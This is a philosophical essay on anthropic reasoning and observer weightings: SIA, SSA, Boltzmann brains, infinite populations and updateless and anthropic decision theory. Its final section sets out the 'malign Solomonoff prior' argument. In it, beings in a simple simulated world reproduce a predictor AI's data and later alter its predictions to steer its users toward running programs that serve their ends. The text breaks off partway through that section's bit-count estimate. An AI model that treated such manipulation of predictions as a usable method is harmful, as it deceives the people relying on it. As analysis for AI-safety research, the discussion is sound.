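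The odds in favour of A can still have a limit when the observers within each world have equal weights, provided that B's observers get shorter numbers than A's. Four digits are enough for B. A universal distribution includes programs that use this shorter format, which takes some number c of extra bits to specify. Leaving aside the instructions for reading an observer's evidence, which both theories need, B's total weight is then at least 2^(−c) × 10/16. The odds in favour of A therefore cannot exceed 1.6 × 2^c, however many observers A has. This limit depends on the machine, and a high enough limit makes little practical difference. If c is 20 bits, for example, the limit is about 1.7 million to one, which could still leave A slightly ahead after the experiment.

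Neal accepts SIA's result when the theories differ in how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size, but he thinks the puzzle supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe. Coordinate locators also treat these two cases differently. Packing a trillion times more observers into the same space gives A the full factor of a trillion. Making the universe a trillion times larger at the same density lengthens each coordinate by about 40 bits, which cancels the gain exactly. Search locators would give no advantage in either case if the philosopher's evidence is equally common among observers under both theories.

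The trillion also depends on how the prior divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and it is equally likely that all of them have life or that only one does. SIA then favours life everywhere by a trillion to one. But if each planet independently has an even chance of life, the expected number of inhabited planets is half a trillion, and SIA raises it by only one half of a planet. This second prior already makes an almost empty universe extremely improbable, so applying SIA changes little.

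The experiment is the only evidence in the story that bears on A and B, and everyone can agree that it favours B by a million to one. The philosopher's factor of a trillion comes from her weighting and from the decision to treat two such different populations as equally plausible, neither of which she adopted because of an observation.

### Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance, when matter briefly fluctuates into the arrangement of a brain with false memories. Azhar and colleagues explain how the standard model of cosmology can lead to them. If empty space is perfectly stable, the universe will keep expanding until almost nothing is left in it except a faint thermal glow with a temperature T of about 2 × 10^(−34) electronvolts. The probability of a fluctuation with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). This is extremely small for a brain, but if the universe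 lasts forever, infinitely many will form. Even in a universe that ends after a very long time, they could vastly outnumber the ordinary observers with the same evidence. Anyone who gives equal weight to every observer with her evidence should then be almost certain that she is a Boltzmann brain.

Some people hope that a universal distribution avoids this conclusion because Boltzmann brains are hard to locate. Carlsmith, who had not examined the idea closely, illustrates it with a world that contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and a library of every possible book of a certain length. Many books in the library contain the play, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than directions to any of them.

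A rough calculation supports the hope. The energy in 1.4 kilograms of matter is about 8 × 10^35 electronvolts, so E/T is about 4 × 10^69. Locating such a rare fluctuation among all the places and times where it might have happened takes around 6 × 10^69 bits. If the program for the universe already fixes its history, a few hundred bits can specify where and when an ordinary brain exists, with time counted from the Big Bang. Printing the evidence directly would take a few billion bits, far fewer than finding it among the fluctuations. A longer-lasting universe contains more Boltzmann brains, but their coordinates get longer too, so their total weight remains negligible.

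This is one of the few comparisons between duplicates that no reasonable change of machine could reverse, since an interpreter of a few thousand bits cannot make up for 10^69. However, the calculation depends on a theory with a simple starting point, such as the Big Bang, and ordinary observers fairly close to it. In a universe that had always been a thermal bath, where even orderly regions were rare fluctuations, ordinary observers would lose this advantage.

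Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that no choice of probabilities over observers can remove the problem. He considers theories dominated by Boltzmann brains "cognitively unstable", meaning they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. Suppose a physicist accepts such a theory because of her measurements. The theory implies that almost everyone with her evidence is a Boltzmann brain, so she concludes that she probably is one. But then her measurements probably never took place, and, as McQueen and Müller point out, the reasoning that led her to the theory is just as doubtful. She has therefore lost her grounds for accepting the theory and for thinking that Boltzmann brains are common.

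With equal weights, this is a serious problem. Someone who gives Boltzmann brains almost no weight avoids it, because she can accept the theory and still conclude that she is an ordinary observer with reliable memories. Her beliefs are stable, but her Boltzmann duplicates hold the same beliefs for the same apparent reasons, and they are wrong. None of her evidence supports her weighting over one that favours them. She is therefore justified only if she can defend the weighting without relying on observation. The figure of 10^69 bits doesn't help, because it comes from the physics whose reliability is in doubt.

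An observer cannot rule out being a Boltzmann brain by waiting to see whether she survives. A Boltzmann brain would almost certainly dissolve within moments, but a minute later her evidence for having survived is a memory, and new Boltzmann brains will have formed with that memory too. If a theory predicts enough Boltzmann brains, they will include duplicates of her at every moment of her life.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but finds it disturbing to need a special principle to reject them. He argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough if one can calculate the probability of one's observation under each theory. Azhar and colleagues doubt this because the argument seems to assume that its reader could follow and check it even if he were a Boltzmann brain. One must also decide which observers to include in the calculation,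 since finding the probability of "one's observation" in a universe with many observers requires weighting them.

*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives an example in which the same experience can support predicting that space will decay, that it will last, or neither, depending on the anthropic assumption and the reference class. In one theory, the universe has a very long final era that produces trillions of times more Boltzmann brains than there ever were humans. In the other, space decays within 100 billion years, which prevents this. Most Boltzmann brains have chaotic experiences, so under SSA with a class that includes them, our orderly experience is very strong evidence for the decay. If the class contains only observers with exactly our evidence, that evidence has a probability of 1 under both theories and so favours neither. Under SIA, the chaotic brains don't count, and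 our experience favours neither theory unless the long era also produces many duplicates of us, in which case it favours the long era.

Azhar and colleagues propose a different reason for rejecting these theories. Let T₁ be a theory on which everyone with my evidence is an ordinary observer, and T₂ a theory on which only one in a trillion is. If the two theories start out equally probable and duplicates get equal weight, the four possibilities are as follows.

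| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| T₁ is true and I am an ordinary observer | 50% |
| T₁ is true and I am a Boltzmann brain | 0 |
| T₂ is true and I am an ordinary observer | 0.00000000005% |
| T₂ is true and I am a Boltzmann brain | almost 50% |

Science is possible only for an ordinary observer. There is practically no chance that T₂ is true and that I can also do science, so T₂ is no use as a scientific theory. Azhar and colleagues stress that this does not make T₂ false, and they know of no sound way to rule it out. They criticise Carroll for suggesting that we give such theories a prior at or near zero, because this wrongly treats the problem as one of how believable the theories are.

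Their argument is more careful than one that claims to refute T₂, but it leaves the probability that T₂ is true at 50%. It also depends on equal weights. If ordinary observers had 99% of the weight under T₂, the probability that T₂ is true and I can do science would be 49.5%, and T₂ would be almost as useful as T₁.

Srednicki and Hartle had defended such theories in roughly this way, with a xerographic distribution that gives weight only to places close enough to a big bang. Azhar and colleagues again object that the distribution is freely chosen. This objection is weaker against a universal distribution, which would produce similar weights as a by-product of counting time from a simple beginning. Evidence from telescopes and particle physics bears on how long the universe will last and how stable space is. It does not determine how much weight a brain that formed by chance should have, and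 any conclusion about whether we are such brains depends on that weight.

### Infinite populations

In a universe that lasts forever, nobody can count the duplicates. In a version of the coin toss with an endless row of rooms, God fills the first ten of every hundred rooms on heads and the first 90 of every hundred on tails. Both worlds contain infinitely many people, so SIA cannot compare them. SSA gives them the same probability if everyone in the class has the same evidence. Neither rule can give equal positive weights to the people in either world.

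A natural replacement for the number of people is their density. One tenth of the rooms are full on heads and nine tenths on tails, so weighting the worlds by density gives heads a probability of 1/10, as in the finite case. But as with the endless red and blue cycles, the fraction depends on the order in which the rooms are counted. Someone who alternated between full and empty rooms would find half of them full in both worlds, so the probability of heads would be 1/2.

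Unlike rooms in a row, space has no obvious order in which to count observers. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* proposes drawing larger and larger balls around any point and finding the limit of the density of observers inside them. If the density is bounded, the choice of starting point doesn't affect the limit, but the shape of the expanding region can, as an example from Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr shows. Suppose observers on an infinite plane live only within five degrees of due north, south, east or west of a central point. Expanding circles give a density of 40/360, or 11.1%. Expanding squares give 8.7% if their sides face the four directions and 16.1% if their corners point in those directions.

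Circles are defensible here because nothing in the physics singles out the directions of a square. But for some arrangements, even circles give no answer. For example, populated and empty rings could alternate around a small empty disc, each ring with the same area as everything inside it. The density after each new ring would be 1/2, then 1/4, 5/8, 5/16 and 21/32, and it would never settle, eventually swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. According to the paper, such a large-scale structure is very unlikely in our universe. That is reasonable, but it means the rule works only because our universe happens not to be arranged this way.

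Comparing two universes also requires a common unit of volume. If everything in one universe is half as long as its counterpart in another, the first has eight times as many observers per unit of volume, although nobody inside could notice the difference. The paper suggests measuring volume by the greatest amount of information a region can hold, so that shrinking everything doesn't change the density of observers. This works for a universe made of discrete cells. In a continuous universe, the position of a single particle can take infinitely many bits to specify, and the paper leaves open how to define the unit.

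*Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Arntzenius and Dorr, 2016) takes a more general approach, developing a Bayesian framework that covers hypotheses with infinite populations and using it to make sense of how cosmologists already reason about them. Such a framework can show what follows from a prior over places in an infinite world, but someone still has to supply the prior.

A universal distribution does supply one. With the three-symbol code for room numbers, the probability of heads in the endless version is about 43%, close to the 44% with ten and 90 people. The sum always has a limit, so the ring example is not a problem either. However, the answer changes if the locators number people instead of rooms. The first person then has the same weight in both worlds, as does the second, and so on, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

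The two methods also depend on opposite parts of the universe. Emptying the first million rooms would not change the density. Under the three-symbol code, the first ten rooms contain about 99% of the weight in the heads world, so the infinitely many rooms beyond them hardly matter. Limiting densities depend on the order and shape of the count, and may not exist. Locator weights always exist but give more weight to whatever the numbering puts first. Evidence may show that the universe is infinite and what share of the nearby planets have life, but no one's evidence determines the order in which to count or where the numbering starts.

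### Conditioning without a weighting

Neal tries to avoid such choices. He objects that SSA and SIA are both ad hoc and that a reference class has no connection to anyone's beliefs about the world. He thinks it expresses an ethical judgement at most. If the reference class is broad enough, the result of combining SSA with SIA doesn't depend on it, which he takes as a hint that a simpler principle lies behind both.

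He proposes full non-indexical conditioning. An observer should use all her evidence, including every detail of her memories, except the fact that the memories are hers. She asks only how probable it is under each theory that *someone* with exactly these memories exists.

One of Neal's examples shows why it is essential to use every detail. You are one of between 1 and 20 people in an experiment, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each person tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that someone recorded this sequence, the probability that there are 20 people rises from 5% to 6.9%. If you take into account that you were recruited, it rises to 9.5%. The 6.9% figure is too low because there are only eight possible sequences, so in a large group several people probably got yours. A lifetime of memories is much less likely to occur twice, which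 lets Neal's method recover the correct figure without mentioning "you".

The ten-and-90 coin toss makes a good test. Suppose that the people now have different random memories, and that each has a one in a million chance of having exactly yours. The probability that someone has your memories is

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^n,

where n is the number of people. For small n, this is close to n/1,000,000, so tails makes your memories nine times as probable as heads does and the probability of heads is 1/10. Now let God make the world larger, with the same coin deciding between ten and 90 people in each of many identical buildings.

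| People on heads | People on tails | Probability of heads, Neal's method | Probability of heads, SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 14% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 50% | 10% |

As the population grows, someone almost certainly has your memories whichever way the coin landed, so that person's existence stops favouring tails. In Carlsmith's original case, the people are identical from the start, so Neal's method gives 1/2 even with only ten and 90 of them. The method gives SIA's answer when duplicates are rare and SSA's when they are certain to exist.

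Neal knows about this limit. For these puzzles, he advocates considering only universes that may be very large but are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories, and he warns that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere. This precaution is sensible for questions such as how common life is in our galaxy. But the whole difficulty in the cases discussed here comes from duplicate observers, and a cosmological theory may predict them.

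The method yields almost no information in an infinite universe. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that a black hole has a tiny probability of emitting a brain in any given conscious state. If there are infinitely many black holes, every possible observation occurs somewhere with probability 1. Measuring the Big Bang's leftover radiation at 2.7 kelvin then cannot count against a theory that the true temperature is 5 kelvin, because somebody is certain to get that reading on either theory.

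Azhar and colleagues criticise the same style of reasoning in Hartle and Srednicki, using a textbook problem about two urns. One holds two white balls and eight black ones, and the other eight white and two black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. The usual answer is that the probability that they picked the mostly black urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If we used only the fact that the urn contained at least one white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, because both urns do.

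We get 1/5 only if we treat the white ball as a draw in which each ball had the same chance. The physical draw justifies this for the urn. For an observer in an infinite universe, a weighting has to replace the physical draw, and full non-indexical conditioning does not include one. It also cannot help a Joe who wants to know which room he is in, because every theory he is considering already implies that each room contains someone with his memories.

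## Decisions when the weights cannot be checked

People who weight duplicates differently expect to see the same things, so no observation can settle their disagreement. It matters in practice when someone has to make a choice whose result depends on which duplicate she is.

### A bet in two rooms

Carlsmith imagines that God puts you to sleep and wakes you twice, once in Room 1 and once in Room 2. Neither waking remembers the other. Each time, someone offers you a bet that pays $30 if you are in Room 1 and costs you $70 if you are in Room 2. You care only about your present waking. If w is the weight you give to being in Room 1, the bet is worth

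30w − 70(1 − w) = 100w − 70 dollars.

With the three-symbol code for room numbers, w is 75% and the bet is worth $5, so you should accept. With equal weights it is worth −$20, so you should refuse. The bet breaks even when w is 70%.

The two wakings have the same evidence and reason the same way, so they make the same choice. If they accept, one wins $30 and the other loses $70, so together they lose $40. This total doesn't depend on the weights, but the $5 and the −$20 both do, since the −$20 comes from weighting the two wakings equally.

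Carlsmith points out that if God kept repeating the procedure, the wakings as a group would go broke. After 100 repetitions, they would have lost $4,000. But someone committed to 75/25 can predict that loss exactly. She expected that she herself would probably be in Room 1, not that the group would profit, so the loss gives her no reason to change her mind.

A successor can't check the weights from her own results either. Suppose Nora's successors accept the bet in each of their ten duplications, and each keeps a running total that includes her predecessors' wins and losses. A successor who was in Room 1 k times has a total of 100k − 700 dollars, so she is ahead only if k is at least 8. By head count, 5% of the final observers are ahead and 83% have lost money. By 75/25 weights, the figures are 53% and 22%. A successor who has lost money can blame bad luck and accept again, since each weighting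 does best by its own standard.

The bet does create a conflict for someone who cares about both wakings. The evening before, she would pay up to $40 to stop anyone from offering it, although she knows that with 75/25 weights and no concern for the other waking, she will accept it twice. She and her later wakings disagree about whose money matters, even though they agree about everything that will happen.

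### How real, or how much one cares

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. They might express beliefs about which world is the only real one, or about which of many real worlds one lives in. They might measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the weights might express how much one cares about each.

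Dai thinks all four accounts have trouble with arbitrariness. Weights that someone holds before observing anything should represent total ignorance, but a universal distribution already contains information about which universal machine they used. Dai argues that appealing to useful information evolution has built into our genes doesn't solve this, because evolution would then be doing something like Bayesian updating, which needs its own starting point. He leans towards the account based on care because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he concedes that this adds another hard problem about values to the existing ones.

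The 75% for Room 1 means different things in the last two accounts. If it measures reality, the waking in Room 1 somehow exists three times as much as the other. This would be a fact that someone could get wrong, although you could not detect it in either waking. If it measures care, you care three times as much about what happens to you in Room 1 as in the other room. Another person could care equally about both without making a mistake, so no evidence could show that either weighting is wrong.

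We can't tell from someone's choices which meaning they have in mind, because decisions depend only on the product of probability and value. Suppose one person thinks Room 1 is three times as probable as Room 2 and values every dollar equally. Another thinks the rooms are equally probable but values a dollar in Room 1 three times as much. The second person values Carlsmith's bet at 1/2 × 3 × 30 − 1/2 × 70 = 10 units, twice the first person's $5. The second person's valuation is double the first's for every bet, so they always make the same choices.

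Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, had already tried out the idea on the "everything" mailing list. In the example, universe A has a measure of 0.9 and universe B a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment that gives "a" in A and "b" in B. An even bet of $10 on "a" has an expected value of $8, but Dai argued that someone who cared only about B could rationally refuse it.

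Finney objected that in a single universe, someone could also care only about what happens if an event with a 10% chance occurs. He said this might be rational in a sense but would turn out badly in practice. Dai answered that in a single universe, evolution would eliminate such people. In a multiverse, they would survive and do very well in the universes they cared about, where people with Finney's attitude would do poorly. Finney thought the two attitudes were not symmetric because we are more likely to encounter worlds with a high measure, since "that is what measure means".

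Finney also argued that measure must be more than a label. Labeling two simulated worlds 0.9 and 0.1 changes nothing for the people inside. But if we run one simulation nine times as often as the other, he thought its inhabitants might plausibly be more likely to experience that world. Dai replied that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and that it was still unclear why anyone should care nine times as much about their world.

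Finney is right that a theory must link measure to experience to predict anything. In ordinary prediction, that link lets us test the theory. But when applied to duplicates, the link has no observable consequences, so anyone who believes in degrees of reality must do so without such a test.

### Why Dai moved to updateless decision theory

Dai's main argument against the absolute self-selection assumption was a game, which he reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a simulation with no hope of escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. If the die landed on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer.

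Dai treats the ten outcomes as ten equally weighted universes. They contain 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the universe where the die shows 0. If all copies have equal weight, you should be 91% confident that the die shows 0. But all the copies run the same program, so they must give the same answer, and the scientist supports only one family in each universe. Answering "no" helps the family in nine universes and answering "yes" helps it in one, so Dai would answer "no".

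One commenter thought the 91% could still be correct, as long as the prize is counted once per universe and not once per copy. Another pointed out that a universal distribution might not give 91%, because specifying one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of the copying and leave the probability at 10%. Both comments seem right, so the game does not refute UDASSA's weights. But the decision doesn't depend on them, because "no" is the better answer whether the probability of 0 is 91% or 10%.

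Dai concluded that the measure of the outcomes one can affect matters, not the measure of one's own observer-moment. He left UDASSA before he had a full replacement, but in a later comment, quoted on the wiki page *UDASSA*, he said he had given it up in favour of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, a person picks a policy, which is a rule for what to do on each possible set of evidence, without first working out where she is. She judges the policy by its results in every world where someone follows it, and the worlds keep the weights they had before she observed anything. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, "You're all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are.

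The main argument against updating comes from a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. A being called Omega, who can predict your behaviour, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying looks like a loss. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that someone using either of the two most common decision theories would refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. An updateless chooser pays, because she still counts the world where the coin landed heads.

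The theory needs a source for its weights, and in 2011 Dai suggested combining it with a "universal measure of care". Someone who used this measure would rely on a universal distribution to decide how much each observer-moment matters to her, without claiming that some exist more than others. Dai added that her care could also depend on other things, since human values are complicated and need not take the simplest possible form. She could therefore refuse to risk her life just to keep a thick computer.

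### Whether care solves the problem or moves it

If the weights are values, nobody has to explain how a person could discover the true weights. But values can still be criticised, and Carlsmith finds these hard to defend. He imagines caring about the Joes according to their room numbers, and then apologising to the Joe in Room 100 for giving Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm.

With the three-symbol code, Room 1 has 3^6 = 729 times the weight of Room 100, so a chooser with these weights would still save the arm if it was worth more than 729 lollipops. Carlsmith grants that such preferences are coherent, but caring more about people with green hats is also coherent, and the suffering of people without them is just as real. Even a purely selfish version is odd, since a Joe who finds himself in Room 100 is unlikely to mind losing an arm any less.

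A defender can repeat Dai's point that values need not be simple. She might use the universal distribution to weight worlds and care equally about all the people in each one. That avoids discriminating by room number, but only by giving up the universal distribution as the weighting of duplicates. The equal weights then come from the moral judgement that identical people matter equally, which many people would accept and which needs no support from observation.

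A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* feared that the account would make belief a matter of taste. If all worlds are real, everything goes well for him in infinitely many of them, so he could care only about those and would have no reason to avoid wishful thinking. Someone who replied accepted that moral philosophy, not rationality, would set the initial weights, but asked whether he would really put all his money into lottery tickets. If he wouldn't, he already cares about simple, lawful worlds.

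The reply works for lottery tickets because people have firm habits about them, but they have no such habits about duplicates in numbered rooms. The account based on care therefore replaces the question of which weights are true with the question of which weights a person should have. The second question doesn't depend on a hidden fact, but it can't be answered by observation either.

### Anthropic decision theory

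A chooser need not assign probabilities to being each duplicate if the decision depends only on agreed facts and the chooser's values. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, develops this approach with a version of Sleeping Beauty. Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He asks for the highest price she should pay.

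If the price is £x, Beauty buys one coupon on heads and two on tails, since both of her wakings on tails make the same choice. Suppose she wants the total gain of all her wakings to be as large as possible. Buying is then worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she cares about their average gain instead, the doubling disappears:

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x.

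She should then pay up to 50p. Someone would pay these same prices for a single coupon if she gave tails a probability of 2/3, as under SIA, or 1/2, as under SSA. In both calculations, though, the coin's probability stays at 1/2 and only the values change.

Selfish choosers are harder to classify. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if a coin lands tails, but only one of them, chosen with equal probability, exists if it lands heads. A "physically selfish" Beauty is indifferent to the heads world if only Snow White exists there. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty cares about whichever woman exists on heads, because they have the same mind. Neither kind of Beauty cares about Snow White if the coin lands tails.

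| What the chooser values | Highest price | Like the answer of |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money | 67p | SIA |
| Total gain of all copies | 67p | SIA |
| Average gain of all copies | 50p | SSA |
| Herself, physically selfish | 67p | SIA |
| Herself, psychologically selfish | 50p | SSA |

The highest price an averager will pay also depends on how many other people the average includes. With Ω others, it is (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 50p when there is nobody else, about 57p with one other person and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as the number grows. Armstrong compares this to the reference class in SSA, where adding observers also changes the answer. An averager chooses the class by deciding whom to care about.

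Armstrong derives these results from three principles. First, a person can commit her future selves to a choice if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. Second, how a problem came about makes no difference, so newly created copies should act like copies of an earlier Beauty. Third, if two problems offer the same linked choices, with the same payoffs for each person, people should choose the same way in both. Only the selfish cases need the third principle, which is also the easiest to reject. A causal decision theorist, who counts only the effects of her own choice, would object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

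That objection also shows that the price a person will pay for a bet tells us little about her probabilities. Suppose Beauty uses SIA but ignores the other waking's choice. She gives tails a probability of 2/3, so she pays up to 67p for a coupon. If she instead uses SSA, treats both choices on tails as her own and puts the money in a common purse, she also pays up to 67p, because her gain on tails is doubled. Someone watching her buy coupons could not tell which rule she was using.

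People who are not identical can also link their choices if believing in the link makes it true, which Armstrong calls a "self-confirming linking". Two identical people will choose alike even if both believe they will choose differently, so only the belief that they will choose alike confirms itself. In one variation, each copy has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more. The copies can still rely on choosing alike at prices below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices, one might buy and the other refuse if both believed they would choose alike.

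### Large populations and bets on survival

Anthropic decision theory changes the puzzle of the presumptuous philosopher. In Armstrong's version, the larger universe contains a trillion trillion copies of the philosopher and the smaller one contains only one. If the two universes are equally probable and he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. This is less strange than it sounds, because all the copies win if he is right. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds, but by Armstrong's own results this holds only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher would bet like the one who cares about the total.

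Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, draws a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He came to think of himself as all his copies at once and to use ordinary prior probabilities for theories of the universe. But he recommends acting as if the multiverse is huge, because more copies of him could then do more good. His beliefs are no longer presumptuous, but if the stakes grow with the number of copies, it may be just as hard for an experiment to change his actions.

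Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. This argument applies SSA to all humans who will ever live and concludes that extinction is probably closer than ordinary evidence suggests, since we would be unusually early in a long history. He compares two coupons that each pay £1. One pays if an event X happens, which would ensure humanity's survival, and the other pays if an unrelated event Y happens. Both events have probability p. The total population is Ω if humanity survives and a smaller number ω if it does not. To someone who values average welfare, the coupons are worth

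X: p/Ω

Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

If p is 1/2 and survival would make the population a thousand times larger, the Y coupon is worth about 500 times as much. The chooser prefers Y because a pound raises average welfare more when fewer people share it. She still gives survival a probability of 1/2, although her choice makes it look as if she expects extinction. Someone who values total welfare would be indifferent between the coupons.

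This explains why an averager would bet as she does, but someone who asks how likely extinction is, without any bet in mind, may feel that Armstrong has answered a different question. He accepts this. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for these cases, because the usual arguments for using it, such as long-run frequencies, no longer give one answer.

### When the weights drop out

All of these calculations fit one formula. For each policy,

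value = Σ P(world) × Σ c_j × (payoff to duplicate j),

where the second sum covers the duplicates in that world and c_j is how much the chooser cares about duplicate j, or how probable she thinks it is that she is that duplicate. Someone who values the total uses 1 for everyone, and someone who values the average among n duplicates uses 1/n.

The weights make no difference if one policy is better for every duplicate in every world. In Dai's example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and neither gets anything otherwise. The policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" gives both copies $10, so you can choose it without knowing the weight of either copy.

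If duplicates in the same world all get the same payoff, only their combined weight matters. The weights across worlds still matter. In the coupon problem, these depend on the coin's chance of 1/2 and the choice between total and average. In Dai's die game, the family in each universe receives only one payment, so even the number of copies is irrelevant. But his answer would change from "no" to "yes" if the universe where the die shows 0 had more than half of the weight. A fair die settles that question in the game, but nothing comparable settles the initial weights of rival cosmological theories.

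Someone who keeps her initial weights can still respond to evidence. Suppose a million laboratories measure a temperature. Under one theory all but one of them read 2.7 degrees, and under a rival theory only one does. If she gives the theories equal initial weights and values total winnings, she should adopt the policy of betting a dollar on the first theory after reading 2.7, because it produces 999,999 wins if that theory is true and one loss if it is false. She would reject this policy only if she cared about the one misled laboratory about a million times as much as about each of the others.

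The weights matter in Carlsmith's bet because the two wakings are in the same world and get different payoffs. A selfish chooser therefore needs to know how much weight to give each one. If she cares about their total or average payoff, she can refuse the bet without further thought, but then she has already given both wakings equal weight.

The selfish cases in Armstrong's table seem to manage without such weights only because of how he sets them up. Both women get the same payoff on tails, and on heads there is an equal physical chance that either exists. Suppose instead that Beauty always exists on heads and Snow White never does. A physically selfish Beauty should then pay at most 50p, while a physically selfish Snow White, who can never lose, should pay any price below £1. But neither woman knows which one she is. If she gives being Beauty a weight of s, the highest price is

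1/(1 + s) pounds.

With equal weights, this is 67p again. If Beauty has three quarters of the weight, it falls to 57p.

The weights also matter again when populations are infinite. Armstrong says his theory still works with infinitely many observers if there are finitely many options or if there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. But having only two options does not help someone who values the total if each option gives a dollar to infinitely many people. A limit on value helps, but if value adds up over people, the chooser has to favour some people over others, much as the universal distribution does.

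### Acting with several weightings

A person who has not settled on a weighting can look for a choice that does well under every weighting she takes seriously. Suppose she thinks the weight of Room 1 could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Accepting Carlsmith's bet then has an expected value between −$45 and $5, and refusing is always worth $0. Refusing is safer because it gives up at most $5, while accepting could give up $45. If the loss in Room 2 were only $5, the bet would be worth accepting at any Room 1 weight above about 14%, so she could accept it without settling on an exact number.

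The result depends on which weightings she includes. A range wide enough to allow for different universal machines would include weights for Room 1 very close to 0% and to 100%. In the extreme case, she would require an option that is better under every possible weighting. That option would have to be better for every duplicate, because each duplicate gets nearly all the weight under some weighting. Very few decisions include such an option.

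She could instead average the weightings, as Carlsmith tried to do with locators. If she considers only 75/25 and 25/75, she should accept his original bet when she is more than 90% confident in 75/25. That gives a definite answer, but her confidence is another weight that her evidence cannot check.

Sometimes she can use a random process to make the weights irrelevant, as they were for the clones' randomised numbers. If she has to guess which of two rooms she is in, she can toss a fair coin, which gives her an even chance of being right whatever w is. If a correct guess wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1, the gamble is worth 50 cents under every weighting. With n rooms, choosing at random guarantees her a 1/n chance of being right. But she gives up any advantage she could have gained by using the right weighting, if there is one. The method also fails for an endless row of rooms, since no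 random process can give every room in it an equal chance.

Duplicates can achieve something similar by sharing their gains and losses. If Nora signs an agreement before the copying that her successors will split these equally, Carlsmith's bet would cost each of them $20, so both will refuse it. If the bet instead paid $70 in Room 1 and cost $30 in Room 2, each would gain $20, so both would accept. This requires an earlier person who cares about both successors and can enforce the agreement. The Joes have no such predecessor, and duplicates in distant parts of a universe cannot send each other money. Sharing also fails for losses that cannot be divided, such as the loss of an arm.

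Christiano once called UDASSA the only framework he would feel comfortable using to make a real decision. Carlsmith advises people not to base important decisions on it when the result would look bad by ordinary standards. This advice is easy to follow with two rooms, because ordinary standards favour equal weights, which means refusing the bet. In an endless row of rooms, the weights cannot all be equal, and few people have a prior opinion about which Joes should count for more.

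## Predictors that cannot tell a world from a simulation of it

A predictor that uses a universal distribution can be in the same position as a Joe in a white room. Its data might come from a sensor in our world, or from somewhere else that yields exactly the same data. In 2016, Christiano argued that reasoning beings in another simple world might deliberately produce the same data to influence the predictor. Mark Xu worked out the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and people still disagree about whether it succeeds.

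### A second source for the same data

Christiano imagines that we give an AI a camera, record a long sequence of bits, condition the universal distribution on them and use its predictions for economically important decisions. The obvious program that outputs these data simulates our universe and locates the camera in it. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), uses the name Predictoria for the universe where someone relies on the predictor, and Adversaria for a second, hypothetical universe. A program that simulates Adversaria can also output the camera's data if somebody there writes them in the place the program reads.

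Adversaria could be very simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. In some programming languages, the rule takes about six bytes. Xu allows eight more for a starting pattern and two for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, which makes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody has found a pattern that small from which intelligent life develops, so he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

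Inhabitants of Adversaria who understood their own physics could realise that a short program generates their world, and that universal distributions therefore give it weight. They could not see which place the program reads, but they could work out which places are easiest to specify and write the same message in many of them. With enough computing power, they could simulate Predictoria, find the camera's data and write an exact copy. Then, when they cared about a particular prediction, they could write something else. In one of Xu's examples, people ask the predictor which program they should write and run next. Someone in Predictoria who trusted the answer might run a program that serves the aims of Adversaria's inhabitants.

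A program that copies the data and then departs from them need not be longer than one that never departs. The program that copies a million coin flips and then prints heads forever was longer, because it needed about 30 extra bits for the switch. But Adversaria's program contains only the laws and starting pattern of a world, with no instruction to switch. The inhabitants decide to depart for their own reasons.

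### Counting the bits

Suppose the program for our physics takes 500 bits and the camera's locator takes 1,000, so the ordinary program has 1,500 bits. Suppose also that Adversaria takes 128 bits, including the rule for reading it. A one-in-a-thousand chance that its inhabitants take up this project adds about ten bits, for a total of about 138.

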